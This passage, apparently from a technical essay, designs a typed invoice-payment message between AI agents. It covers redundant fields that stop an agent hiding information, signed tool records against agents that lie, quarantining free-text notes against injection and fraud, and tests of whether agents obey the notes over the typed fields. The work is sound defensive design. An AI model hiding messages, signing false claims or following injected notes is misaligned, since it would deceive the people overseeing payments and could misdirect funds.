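| amount | 1200.00 GBP | Rejects the request if the order gives another amount |
| pay_from | 2026-12-14 | Compares it with the terms of the invoice |
| pay_by | 2026-12-18 | Compares it with the terms of the invoice |
| delivery_record | 88213 | Confirms the delivery with the warehouse's system |
| concern | bank_details | Holds the payment unless the value is "none" |
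| note | "Their bank details changed yesterday. Please phone them first." | Sends it to a clerk and removes it from the request |

The harness still writes the envelope. The old "payee" and "priority" fields are gone, because software can find the supplier from the invoice number and work out the priority from the due date. The two dates let the payments agent choose the day.

Because the amount is redundant, software can use it to catch mistakes. If the purchasing agent wrote 4417 instead of 4471, the amount would probably not match the order. Only one amount can pass this check, so the field gives the agent no extra room to hide information in the message.

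The delivery record replaces the written claim that the warehouse had checked the paper. A signature on that claim would prove only who sent it: "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie" (*PCM*, 2026). The protocol in *PCM* sends agents' tool calls through a signing service that the agents can't control, so a message can carry evidence of what the tool returned. The warehouse's system could sign its delivery records in the same way.

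The "concern" field accepts "none", "bank_details", "delivery", "price" or "other". It lets the purchasing agent stop a payment even when no other field fits the problem. A fraudster who controlled the purchasing agent could use it to delay payments, but not to redirect them.

The harness has to remove the note before it puts the request into the payments agent's context window. Otherwise the model would read the note and the fields in one stream, and they would not be separate in practice. The clerk can release or cancel the payment, or correct a field. If there are many notes, a model without tools could sort them by topic, similar to the quarantined models used against prompt injection. A fraudster could plant a false phone number in the note, so the clerk should call the number already on file.

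Evidence from hospitals suggests that removing the free-text note, though simpler, would lose useful information. *Additional Value From Free-Text Diagnoses in Electronic Health Records* compared the complaints that physicians chose from a drop-down menu with the text they entered beside it. The text contained a great deal that the menu had not captured.

### When the note takes over

Messages that combine typed fields with free text typically fail when senders put the real content in the free text. Senders then fill in the typed fields only to pass validation, and receivers learn to read the free text instead, so the fields no longer affect what receivers do even though every message is valid.

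According to *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions*, the electronic prescribing standard has a structured section for patient directions, but most directions were still sent in a 140-character text field. Prescribers worded even "take one capsule once every day" in many ways, some so ambiguous that pharmacists had to call the prescriber. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* identifies another possible source of errors when prescribers continue the directions in a separate notes field.

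Nobody seems to have measured this drift among AI agents, but common designs allow it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a message with a typed purpose, such as "inform" or "request", and a single text field for the content. An agent could label a message "inform" but ask for a payment in the text. Developers also tend to add only the structure that is required. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that all 1,856 MCP tools it counted had an input schema, but only 234 had an output schema, which is optional.

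In the redesigned invoice message, the payments agent can't act on the note, so the drift would create more work for the clerk. The company could track how often agents choose "other", how long the notes are, and how often the clerk corrects a typed field because of a note. If "other" rises from 2% of requests to 30%, the schema probably lacks something agents need, or they have found prose easier to write.

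If the receiving agent does read the note, the company has to test whether it follows the note or the typed fields when they conflict. The company could copy past requests into a test environment and create conflicts, for example by leaving "amount" at £1,200 and writing £2,100 in the note. If the payments agent tries to pay £2,100, the "amount" field doesn't control what it pays.

A second test replaces each note with an irrelevant one and counts how many decisions change. It needs a control because models sometimes change their answers when any part of the input changes. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), a message about a different question still changed some of the receiving model's answers, though fewer than the real message did. The company could therefore run each request again with its original note plus an irrelevant sentence. If replacing the notes changed 120 of 1,000 decisions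 and adding the sentence changed 15, about 105 of the changes were probably due to the notes' content. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) applies the same principle to latent messages by changing their content while keeping the channel fixed.

When notes keep giving the same reason, the designer can use them to decide which field to add next. Agora's rule of negotiating a protocol after a set number of similar requests would work here too. For instance, after five notes about suppliers' early-payment discounts, software could propose a field for the discount and its deadline. A person should approve the change, because it would let the payments agent act on information that previously had to go through the clerk.
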